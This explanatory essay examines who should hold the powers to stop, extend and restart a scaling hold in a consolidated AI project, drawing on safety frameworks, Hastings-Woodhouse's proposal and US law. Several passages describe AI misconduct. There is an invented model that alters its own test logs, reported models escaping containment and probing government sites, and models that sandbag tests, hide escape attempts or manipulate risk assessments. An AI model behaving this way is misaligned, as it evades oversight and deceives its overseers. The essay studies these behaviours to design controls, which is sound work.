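# Who decides to hold or restart scaling in a single national or multinational AI project

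## The decision and the kinds of project in which it would be made

A consolidated project is a single effort that does all frontier AI development in its territory. It may be run by a government, contracted by one, or shared among several. A frontier model is one at least as capable as any model built so far. Some plans for advanced AI would create such a project and have it pause when its models can help with alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend) but cannot yet cause a catastrophe. This pause is called a hold. During a hold, the project does not train more capable models or use them internally, but it continues to work with existing models. A restart is the decision to end a hold and move on to more capable models.

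No consolidated project exists as of December 2026, so the evidence on how one should decide comes from published proposals, existing law, simple arithmetic and the record of other institutions.

### Why stop at that level, and why in one project

Part of the argument for stopping at a middling level of capability is that researchers would have more to study than if they stopped earlier. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception. Researchers would have had little to work on. He thinks current models offer a great deal of evidence about how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.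 Capable models may also do part of the research, which is another reason not to stop too early.

Amodei does not want a hold, though. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders time to check the work, while training continues. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, has a related worry about how a hold would end, because halting and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder.

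People who do want a halt also disagree with Amodei about its length. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favor a worldwide halt on frontier development and think it might take decades to gain the understanding needed to resume safely. The length matters for designing the decision because the officials who begin a one-year hold will probably still be in office to end it, while nearly all of them would have left office before a hold of decades ended.

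A single project is proposed because competing companies find it hard to stop scaling. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Earlier proposals tried to solve this by agreement. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, sets out a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers are told and pause related work too. All of them resume only once they have met safety thresholds. Every step requires rivals to trust one another's tests. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are also legally difficult without government support.

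In a consolidated project, management can order a hold on scaling. There is no domestic competitor to take the lead while the project waits, and no agreement among rivals to enforce. Foreign competitors remain, so a hold still risks losing ground to them. Although the order is easy to give, the person with the authority to give it may not want to.

### Three forms of project

The first possible form is a state agency, in which public employees would do the research, the executive would appoint the head, and the legislature would set the budget. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) outlines a version that would split the companies in two. The research side would become something like the US national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and the data centers would run like public water or power utilities, under local or regional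 ownership. The laboratory's director could then order a hold, and the data center operators could enforce it by withholding computing power.

A government could instead contract the work to a company or group of companies. Company executives would then run the project, while officials set the terms, inspected the work and paid for it. The United States already runs its nuclear weapons laboratories this way, with contractors managing sites that the government owns. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a looser version, in which laboratories stay privately owned but are subject to security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. It rates this as more likely for the United States than outright state ownership. A company paid for delivering stronger models would lose money during a hold unless its contract also covered that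 time.

In a multinational consortium, several states would own the project together. A director and an international staff would run it, and a council of member states would appoint the director and decide major questions, much as the council of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, appoints its director-general. Who could hold or restart scaling would depend on the members' voting rules and, to some degree, on where the data centers are, because the host state's police could physically reach them.

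A project can combine these forms. For example, a consortium might hire a company to do the work, or an agency might buy its computing power from a private cloud provider. Whatever form the project takes, who runs it from day to day does not determine who may stop it.

### Five powers inside one decision

"Who decides on the hold" sounds like a single question. It covers at least five powers:

- to stop at once, when something looks wrong and there is no time for a meeting;
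- to confirm the hold, which means judging within days whether the emergency stop was justified and should stand;
- to extend the hold when its first term runs out;
- to restart;
- to choose what the held models are used for in the meantime, and by whom.

Each of these decisions can belong to a different person or body, as an invented case shows. Suppose the United States has contracted one company to do all frontier development. An engineer on the testing team finds that a model in training has altered its own test logs, and she stops the run. The chief executive has three days to confirm or lift the stop, and confirms it. The hold lapses after 90 days unless a board of outside experts extends it, which the board does once. The president may order a restart, but only after the board has accepted a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. Throughout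 the hold, an official at the Department of Energy allots four-fifths of the existing models' computing time to alignment research and the rest to finding security flaws in hospital software.

The engineer who stopped the run has no vote on restarting it, and the president, who was asleep and several layers of management away, could not have stopped it that night. The energy official cannot extend the hold, but she largely determines whether it is useful because she decides who uses the models during it. If she gave them to the intelligence services instead of alignment researchers, the hold would formally continue but alignment research would make no progress. Exclusive use of the strongest models also brings political power, so the power to decide who uses them needs as much care as the powers to stop and restart scaling.

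The invented rules also have a gap. If the board declines to extend the hold and nobody has approved a safety case, one clause lets the hold lapse and another forbids a restart, so it is unclear whether the company may train. A designer who writes "the board decides" without separating the decision to extend a hold from the decision to restart will probably leave the same gap.

Different people should hold these powers because the decisions differ in the harm a mistake would do and the time available to make them. A needless emergency stop wastes some days of computing time, while a needless extension loses months and perhaps part of a lead over a foreign rival. A mistaken restart could be impossible to undo. The engineer has minutes to decide on a stop, but the people who weigh a restart can take weeks over the evidence.

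### Where things stand in late 2026

For now the companies hold most of these powers over their own models and use them under safety frameworks that they wrote themselves. The top risk tier in OpenAI's framework is "critical", and the company has promised that if a model reaches it, development will halt until stronger safeguards are in place. OpenAI also judges whether a model has reached that tier. In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that several outside experts believed the episode might have crossed the "critical" line. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, but the company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

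On November 30, Anthropic announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making later models more capable (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's newsletter post on the announcement, *AI* (2026). Parekh also reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

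The 14-day wait is a hold on one use of one model and expires automatically. The delay to pretraining is closer to a full hold. Anthropic chose both and set their lengths, and so far no law stops it from shortening them. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks the wait is far too short. He assumes that six more generations of models separate rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level, which he considers optimistic, and six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees, who can check whether the company keeps its promises, but the company still makes the decision.

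The US government has so far dealt mostly with the release of models rather than their training. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government 30 days' access to a model before release, and it rejected any licensing requirement. Yet the same summer Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the process, and it remained unclear who had the authority to delay or restrict a model. By September, Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power that covers only releases would not be enough to hold scaling, because a company could still train a blocked model's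 successor and use the blocked model to do it.

The most direct request for a way to slow training came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* with a count of 1,224 signers, and the Institute for Progress later put the number at over 1,300. The signers warn that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They say that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

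The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text. A tally in Mowshowitz's post lists 546 signers from Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3 percent) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (2 percent). The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized them for softening their message, and said that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed in the same way about its safety.

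The statement does not specify who would use the tools once they exist. One signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that democratic processes, not individual companies, should determine the pace. In September, lawmakers in the New York State Assembly (2026) instead called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves that third parties could verify, while governments caught up. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose starting with US regulation and extending it to other countries later. None of these approaches requires a consolidated project.

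### The argument over public ownership

A separate debate concerns who should own the AI companies. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large one. President Trump said on June 5 that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting a 5 percent government stake in each leading company (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

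A stake of that size would give the public a share of the profits and very little say over training. Even half the shares would give the public control over training only if they carried enough votes to direct management. A state that owns no part of a company may still be able to order a hold through a regulator.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), wants the state to take the companies over entirely, and compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that public agencies could make AI answer to the public instead of to shareholders, but their proposal is for a case in which the companies fail in the financial markets. That has not happened to Anthropic, whose shares were trading above their offer price on November 30. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States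 Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that competition and innovation would suffer. He prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation. His objection is strongest for the years before and after a hold, because a hold is meant to slow new models.

Barnett and Scher raise a problem that is harder for supporters of a hold to dismiss. They say a US national project could put safeguards in place centrally, and they rate its risk of misuse as low. But they rate its risks of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high, because the project they have in mind exists to win a race against other countries. One research question they leave open is how such a project could recognize that its own strategy had become too dangerous.

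## Setting checkpoints and deciding who may stop the work at once

A project racing other countries will notice that its strategy has become too dangerous only if warnings reach someone who can stop the work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the most detailed published scheme for this. She assumes that the US government has taken direct control of all work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She takes no position on whether it should. Her scheme draws on expert interviews and practices in other dangerous industries, and nobody has yet tried it on AI.

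### What engineers must report

The engineers who work directly with a model will usually be the first to see that something is wrong, so the scheme starts by requiring them to report to the project's leaders. They would report at fixed intervals (every quarter, for example), whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, and as soon as a model showed any capability on a list the project had drawn up beforehand. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A project that doubles both its computation and the efficiency of its algorithms quadruples its effective compute.

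When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a sixteenfold increase, OpenAI would test four times, Anthropic twice and Google DeepMind once.

Requiring frequent reports can lower their quality. In the version history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A national project with a quarterly rule would probably face the same pressure. The capability list matters most here because it does not depend on anyone choosing the right interval.

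Reports would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team, and a risk-monitoring team whose only job is to estimate the project's current level of danger. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system US agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a president who learns within minutes that a model has started to deceive its testers may still not know how to respond.

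A staff member whose concern falls short of an emergency could dispute a decision before a panel of three people from outside their chain of command, as employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already can. To stay anonymous, the employee could have someone else argue the case. US law also protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but an engineer who sees a one-in-twenty chance of disaster might not qualify. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

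### Danger thresholds

A danger threshold is a level of capability at which training or use must stop until the project has adequate safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse sets these thresholds well above the levels at which engineers must report a capability, so that leaders have time to prepare. For instance, if the danger threshold is the ability to guide an amateur through designing and releasing a biological weapon, engineers might have to report a model that can help with two or three of the steps.

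It is hard to say how wide the gap between the tested model and a dangerous one should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, but the company later found that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence. In 2024 it replaced the number with informal estimates. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that many tests in 2025 measured abilities far below the level of a catastrophe. She wants the project to build expensive tests of the dangerous abilities early. If it becomes clear that nobody can develop reliable tests in time, she says, that alone should trigger a hold.

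OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a current example of how companies write thresholds. It has a "High" threshold below the "Critical" one that can halt development. A model that reaches "High" may not go to customers until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, but its training can continue. At both levels, an internal group of safety leaders recommends what to do and company leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

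The upper threshold was first seriously tested in August 2026, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be "Critical" at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it did smaller-scale training and tests. The threshold did lead to a real stop, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company it was supposed to bind was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

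Anthropic's 2023 policy set fixed levels and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next one, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped that approach. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and says that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors' models are as dangerous, the company's board and an independent trust must also approve. Zvi Mowshowitz complains, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

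Anthropic's reason for the change was that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful one sets the pace. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a consolidated project would avoid this problem at home, where one set of thresholds would apply to everybody. The project would still face the problem abroad. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model as long as necessary if it is clearly in the lead, but only until it no longer believes its lead is significant. A national project that copied this clause could restart because another country had caught up, even if the project had learned nothing new about safety.

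The threshold for AI that does AI research is the closest to the purpose of a hold, and it has been among the hardest to define. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and it says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." A board enforcing such a rule would spend much of its time arguing about the usual rate of progress.

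### Four checkpoints and the safety case

Danger thresholds depend on someone noticing a capability. Checkpoints are simpler, because they come at known moments whether or not anyone is worried. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four:

1. before pretraining, once the plans for the run are final;
2. after pretraining and before post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behavior and improves particular skills;
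3. before anyone in the project uses the model, for example to speed up research;
4. before each new permission, such as access to the internet, to sensitive data or to more computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical team must present a safety case to the board, and work continues only if a supermajority of the board approves. The board can approve one internal use of a model and refuse another. For example, it might let a model search for flaws in its own safeguards but not design its successor.

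Only a refusal at the first checkpoint can prevent a more capable model from existing. Refusing is harder at the second, because the project has already paid for most of the training and has a set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A foreign agent could also steal those weights. A hold on scaling would therefore most naturally begin at the first checkpoint, or at the third if the model already exists.

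Safety cases require developers to show that the next step is safe, whereas critics would usually have to show that it is dangerous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set comparable limits for AI, perhaps with a stricter limit on irreversible loss of control than on other harms. Each safety case would also include a plan for emergencies after the model is in use.

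The board needs a risk limit for the whole project as well as for each step, because the fourth checkpoint can recur many times. Suppose the board accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe at every checkpoint, and a model passes ten of them. If the risks are independent, the total is about 1 percent for that model and nearly 5 percent after five such models. The risk-monitoring team could use its running estimates to track how much of the project's limit remains.

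Engineers can calculate a reactor's failure rate from the behavior of known parts, but nobody can yet do this for a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions two possible ways to do it, a thorough understanding of a model's internal workings and mathematical proofs of safety, but she concedes that full safety cases are not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She would keep the requirement anyway and accept that holds are likely as a result.

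### The stop that any staff member may call

Checkpoints may be months apart, and a model could become dangerous in the middle of a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let any member of the technical staff, however junior, stop a run at once by calling a duty officer. No one else's help would be needed to carry out the stop. Senior staff would take turns as duty officer and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of acting.

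The staff member must then justify the stop in a written report to the audit and risk-monitoring teams within the hour. If they find the threat credible, the board and a designated senior official in the executive branch are told within several more hours. The longer the stop lasts, the more senior the person who must approve it. If the matter has not been settled at a lower level, the board decides whether to extend the stop or resume training.

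Other industries already give junior people similar powers. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that halts the line when they suspect a fault. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew members to speak up. Studies of simulated and real flights have found that accidents often follow when warnings don't reach senior crew. Many construction and manufacturing firms have stop-work programs, which let employees refuse to work in dangerous conditions without fear of punishment.

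These examples are good evidence that an organization can give this power to its most junior people and still get its work done. They do not show that those people would catch a dangerous AI model. A factory worker can usually see the fault, and the factory soon learns whether the stop was justified. An engineer watching a training run may see only an odd line in a log, and it could take months to find out what it meant. The legal precedent, *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), is narrower still. It gave US workers the right to refuse a task that they reasonably feared would kill or seriously injure them. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, that right lets a worker stop their own work but not halt an entire project.

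Leaders may also see a danger that engineers cannot, such as a hostile state preparing to attack because it fears what the project is about to build. The scheme therefore gives the president a separate power to halt training immediately, without anyone's agreement. A remote switch would not work because the data centers would be cut off from outside networks to protect them from theft and attack, so the president would have to give the order to the same duty officer.

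This arrangement makes one person essential to both kinds of stop. If the officer is ill, unreachable or working for someone else, neither the engineer nor the president can stop the run through the normal route, so the post needs at least one deputy on site. The equipment must also work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed.

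Hastings-Woodhouse does not say who may end a halt that the president has ordered. A safety case can show that a model is under control but not that a diplomatic crisis is over, and she keeps the board out of questions of strategy. This suggests that ending such a halt would require both the president's consent and the board's approval. A president also might not use the power to halt. In the same week of September 2026 that OpenAI halted training after its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Under a president with that view, halts would depend on the engineers' power to stop a run.

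### One alarm, hour by hour

The following alarm is invented. The sequence of powers comes from Hastings-Woodhouse, but she gives only rough times, so the exact hours are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 2:00 a.m. | A junior engineer sees that a model in training has tried to reach a server outside its test environment. She cannot tell whether the cause is a mistake in the setup. She calls the duty officer. | The engineer, who needs nobody's permission |
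| 2:05 a.m. | The duty officer stops the run. | The engineer; the officer carries out her decision without reviewing it |
| 3:00 a.m. | She sends a one-page justification to the audit and risk-monitoring teams. | A senior manager, who must approve any longer stop |
| 7:00 a.m. | The two teams have read the logs and find the threat credible. They alert the board and the designated official. | Managers of rising seniority, until the board meets |
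| Sunday, 4:00 p.m. | The board meets and extends the stop. | The board |
| Three weeks later | The technical team presents a safety case for resuming the run. | The board, which needs a supermajority to approve |

The engineer could halt the most expensive computation in the country, but her power to do so lasted only an hour. By Sunday evening she had no more say than any other witness. The board's power began later and had no such time limit. The president could also have ordered a halt at any point in these three weeks.

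The alarm could have ended much sooner if, at 2:40 a.m., the audit team had found that someone had mistyped a network address and the model was only following its instructions. The run could then have restarted before 3:00 without anyone having to wake board members or White House officials. Hastings-Woodhouse wants people to resolve alarms at this level where they can, but she warns against hasty fixes. If the model really was trying to escape, and engineers simply penalized it for contacting that server, they might teach it to hide its attempts better.

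### When nobody decides

Suppose a training run is stopped at 3:00 a.m. and the senior manager does not answer the phone. Hastings-Woodhouse says that a stop of more than an hour needs senior approval, which suggests that the run would restart after an hour. But she also says that the team must present a safety case before training resumes, which suggests that it would stay off. She does not say which rule takes priority, so in practice the outcome might depend on who is available.

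Any scheme of this kind has to set a default: either work proceeds unless someone objects, or it stops unless someone approves. A competent board would approve plainly safe steps and refuse plainly dangerous ones under either default. The choice matters when the evidence is unclear, or when people miss a decision because they are absent, afraid or deadlocked.

Recent experience suggests that many important decisions will not be clear-cut. OpenAI could say only that Astra may have reached its critical threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. If the default is to proceed, work can continue despite this kind of uncertainty.

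Older proposals mostly let development continue by default. In the 2023 scheme from Alaga and Schuett, developers carried on until a model failed its tests. Alaga and Schuett wanted the bar for failure to be very high, because a pause is so disruptive, but they also wanted to catch every dangerous model, and they left open how to balance the two. A joint pause was still under discussion in September 2026, when Sam Altman talked at an OpenAI staff meeting about pausing voluntarily alongside rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A consolidated project can adopt a stricter default because it can stop without competitors' agreement.

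OpenAI now uses a stricter default for some alarms. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff from the safety, security and research teams get an urgent call. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If the same rule applied to the manager who does not answer the phone, the run would stay off until somebody with authority had looked at the evidence and decided to resume it.

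The board could not apply this default to everything a project does, because dozens of small training runs might be under way at any time to test settings or find errors. Hastings-Woodhouse would focus the board's attention on the largest model. Small runs can go ahead unless someone objects, as long as the project counts the algorithmic gains they produce. Alaga and Schuett warn that such gains can build up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capability when large-scale training resumes. A trigger based on effective compute would catch some of these gains, because it counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

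Alaga and Schuett also suggest that a restart should require more than the absence of the problem that caused the stop. Suppose a project must stop training a model when it succeeds at half of a set of hacking tasks. If the project could restart as soon as a retest gave 49 percent, ordinary variation between tests would repeatedly stop and restart training. Using a harder and more varied set of tests for the restart avoids this and reduces the temptation to fix only the failure already found.

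Someone other than the people who want to resume should judge whether the project has met that higher bar. When OpenAI stopped training in September 2026, it said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It later restarted after tightening security and cutting frontier training off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Those may well have been the right measures, but OpenAI both set the condition and decided that it had been met.

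### False alarms and sabotage

If thousands of people can stop a run, some will do so by mistake. The training time lost depends mainly on how long each stop lasts. Suppose a project has 2,000 technical staff, and each year one in a hundred of them calls a needless stop. If each stop lasts an hour, the project loses 20 hours a year, or about 0.2 percent of its training time. If each lasts a day, it loses 480 hours, or more than 5 percent. Restarting a large run may take extra time, but the comparison still favors Hastings-Woodhouse's approach of making the first hour of a stop easy to get and every later hour harder.

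The hour limit works less well against someone who means harm. A foreign agent, or an employee who wanted the project to fail, could call one stop after another, each with a plausible page of justification. Hastings-Woodhouse does not propose a limit on repeated stops. A project could require a colleague's signature when the same person calls a second stop on the same evidence. Because the threat of punishment would also silence honest people who were unsure, the project could discipline people only for proven bad faith, not for mistakes.

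Hastings-Woodhouse also offers a weaker version for a project that is very worried about sabotage. Staff could only request a stop, and the audit or risk-monitoring team would have to review the request quickly while the run continued. This would prevent a saboteur from stopping the run directly, but it is safe only if dangers develop more slowly than the review, and nobody knows whether they will. She mentions the speculative possibility that a model could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. Since nobody has ruled this out, she considers an immediate stop more cautious.

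OpenAI's alarm rule is close to the request version. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to review it, so a model could continue for about an hour before anyone had to stop it. The monitoring also uses roughly 20 percent as much computation as the activity it covers. A consolidated project could let staff stop a run at once and use automatic alarms to catch what they miss.

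Alaga and Schuett also worried about strategic pauses. A leading company might call one dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and a company that had fallen behind might call one to catch up. Merging the companies into one project removes the commercial motive, but teams inside the project might still compete for the same chips.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Escalating approval handles bad stops fairly well but does much less to prevent the opposite error, in which everyone follows the procedure and a dangerous model passes. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Such a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or behave well until it had more permissions, without giving the kind of visible sign that the engineer in the invented case happened to get.

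Part of her answer is the safety case itself, which requires a team to argue that there is no danger to find, not just report that its tests found none. The audit team would try to show how the project's methods could fail, and the risk-monitoring team would estimate the risk independently of the people managing it. These measures improve on a single set of pass marks. But all three groups would depend on much of the same evidence, so they could all be wrong if a model had behaved well throughout testing in order to pass.

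Alaga and Schuett suggest secret test questions and long, changing tests that involve people at several stages. Both make it harder for a company to cheat by training its model to pass, but they may not work against a model that can recognize the general style of a test without having seen the questions.

The evidence may also come from AI. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, models might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it. The policy calls for very high standards of evidence at that point. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the risk-monitoring team use the project's own models for forecasting if the board approves. The board might then use a model's forecasts to decide whether to restart scaling, even though the duty officer would be kept away from the same model for fear of its persuasive powers.

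## What a president can order and what a legislature can require

Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president halt a training run without anyone's agreement. Whether a US president could lawfully do that today depends on who pays for the run and who carries it out. A president can direct a federal agency and can hold a contractor to the terms of its contract. To stop a private company that is spending its own money, the president needs a statute that covers it. But inside a consolidated project, current law would do very little to prevent a president from ending a hold and restarting scaling, so any limit on that power would have to come from Congress. US law is the most useful case to work through because nearly all proposals for such a project assume an American one.

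### Powers a president already has

If a federal agency ran the project, the president could order the agency's head to hold scaling, and could dismiss one who refused. The main legal obstacle would be the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which bars a president from leaving appropriated funds unspent merely out of disagreement with their purpose. A hold of a few weeks for safety checks would probably count as an ordinary delay in running a program. A two-year hold would be much harder to defend if Congress had set aside $20 billion for training more capable models. Congress could remove the doubt by stating in the funding law that a hold is a permitted reason not to spend.

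A contracted project is easier to stop. A standard clause in many federal contracts lets the official who manages the contract order work to stop for 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees, even when there is no emergency. Before that time runs out, the official must either cancel the order or terminate the work. The contractor can claim its extra costs. But the clause covers only work under the contract, so a company that was training a second model with its own money could continue training it.

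The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president more power over private business. It lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. A president could use the act to reserve computing time for alignment research during a hold. Using it to take computing power from training would be more contentious, because Congress wrote the act mainly to increase production. To control the general civilian supply of a material, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

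The Defense Production Act also lets a president require companies to provide information. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the act that required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

Declaring a national emergency lets a president use powers in other statutes. The broadest of these statutes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest, so it might not apply to an American company's training run in Texas. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the act is also difficult to use on AI models because it bars controls on "informational materials" and because the existing emergency order on information technology was designed for imports.

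A president without a suitable statute could claim inherent constitutional authority, but the Supreme Court rejected such a claim in the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Harry Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Court ruled that he could not do so without Congress. On that precedent, a president could not merge the AI companies into one project by decree. Justice Robert Jackson added, in an opinion that courts still rely on, that a president's power is weakest when used against the expressed will of Congress. A president who ignored a law forbidding a restart without certain approvals would therefore be in a very weak legal position.

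Classification would help a president keep a hold on scaling secret, though mostly inside a government project. The executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls, or produces, or that others produce for it. That could include model weights trained under a federal contract, but generally not weights a company trained for itself. Atomic energy law restricts information about nuclear weapons no matter who discovers it. Congress would have to pass a similar law to restrict AI information that companies develop on their own.

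### The order against Fable and Mythos

A president's existing powers were first seriously tested on a frontier model in June 2026. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it removed both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

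The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

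The legal dispute was about whether anyone had exported anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. A user who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, and suggests that dangerous answers might count as controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the framework a strained fit. Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, then applied it to foreigners from every country. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

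The two sides also disagreed about the facts, and no independent party had the job of deciding who was right. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

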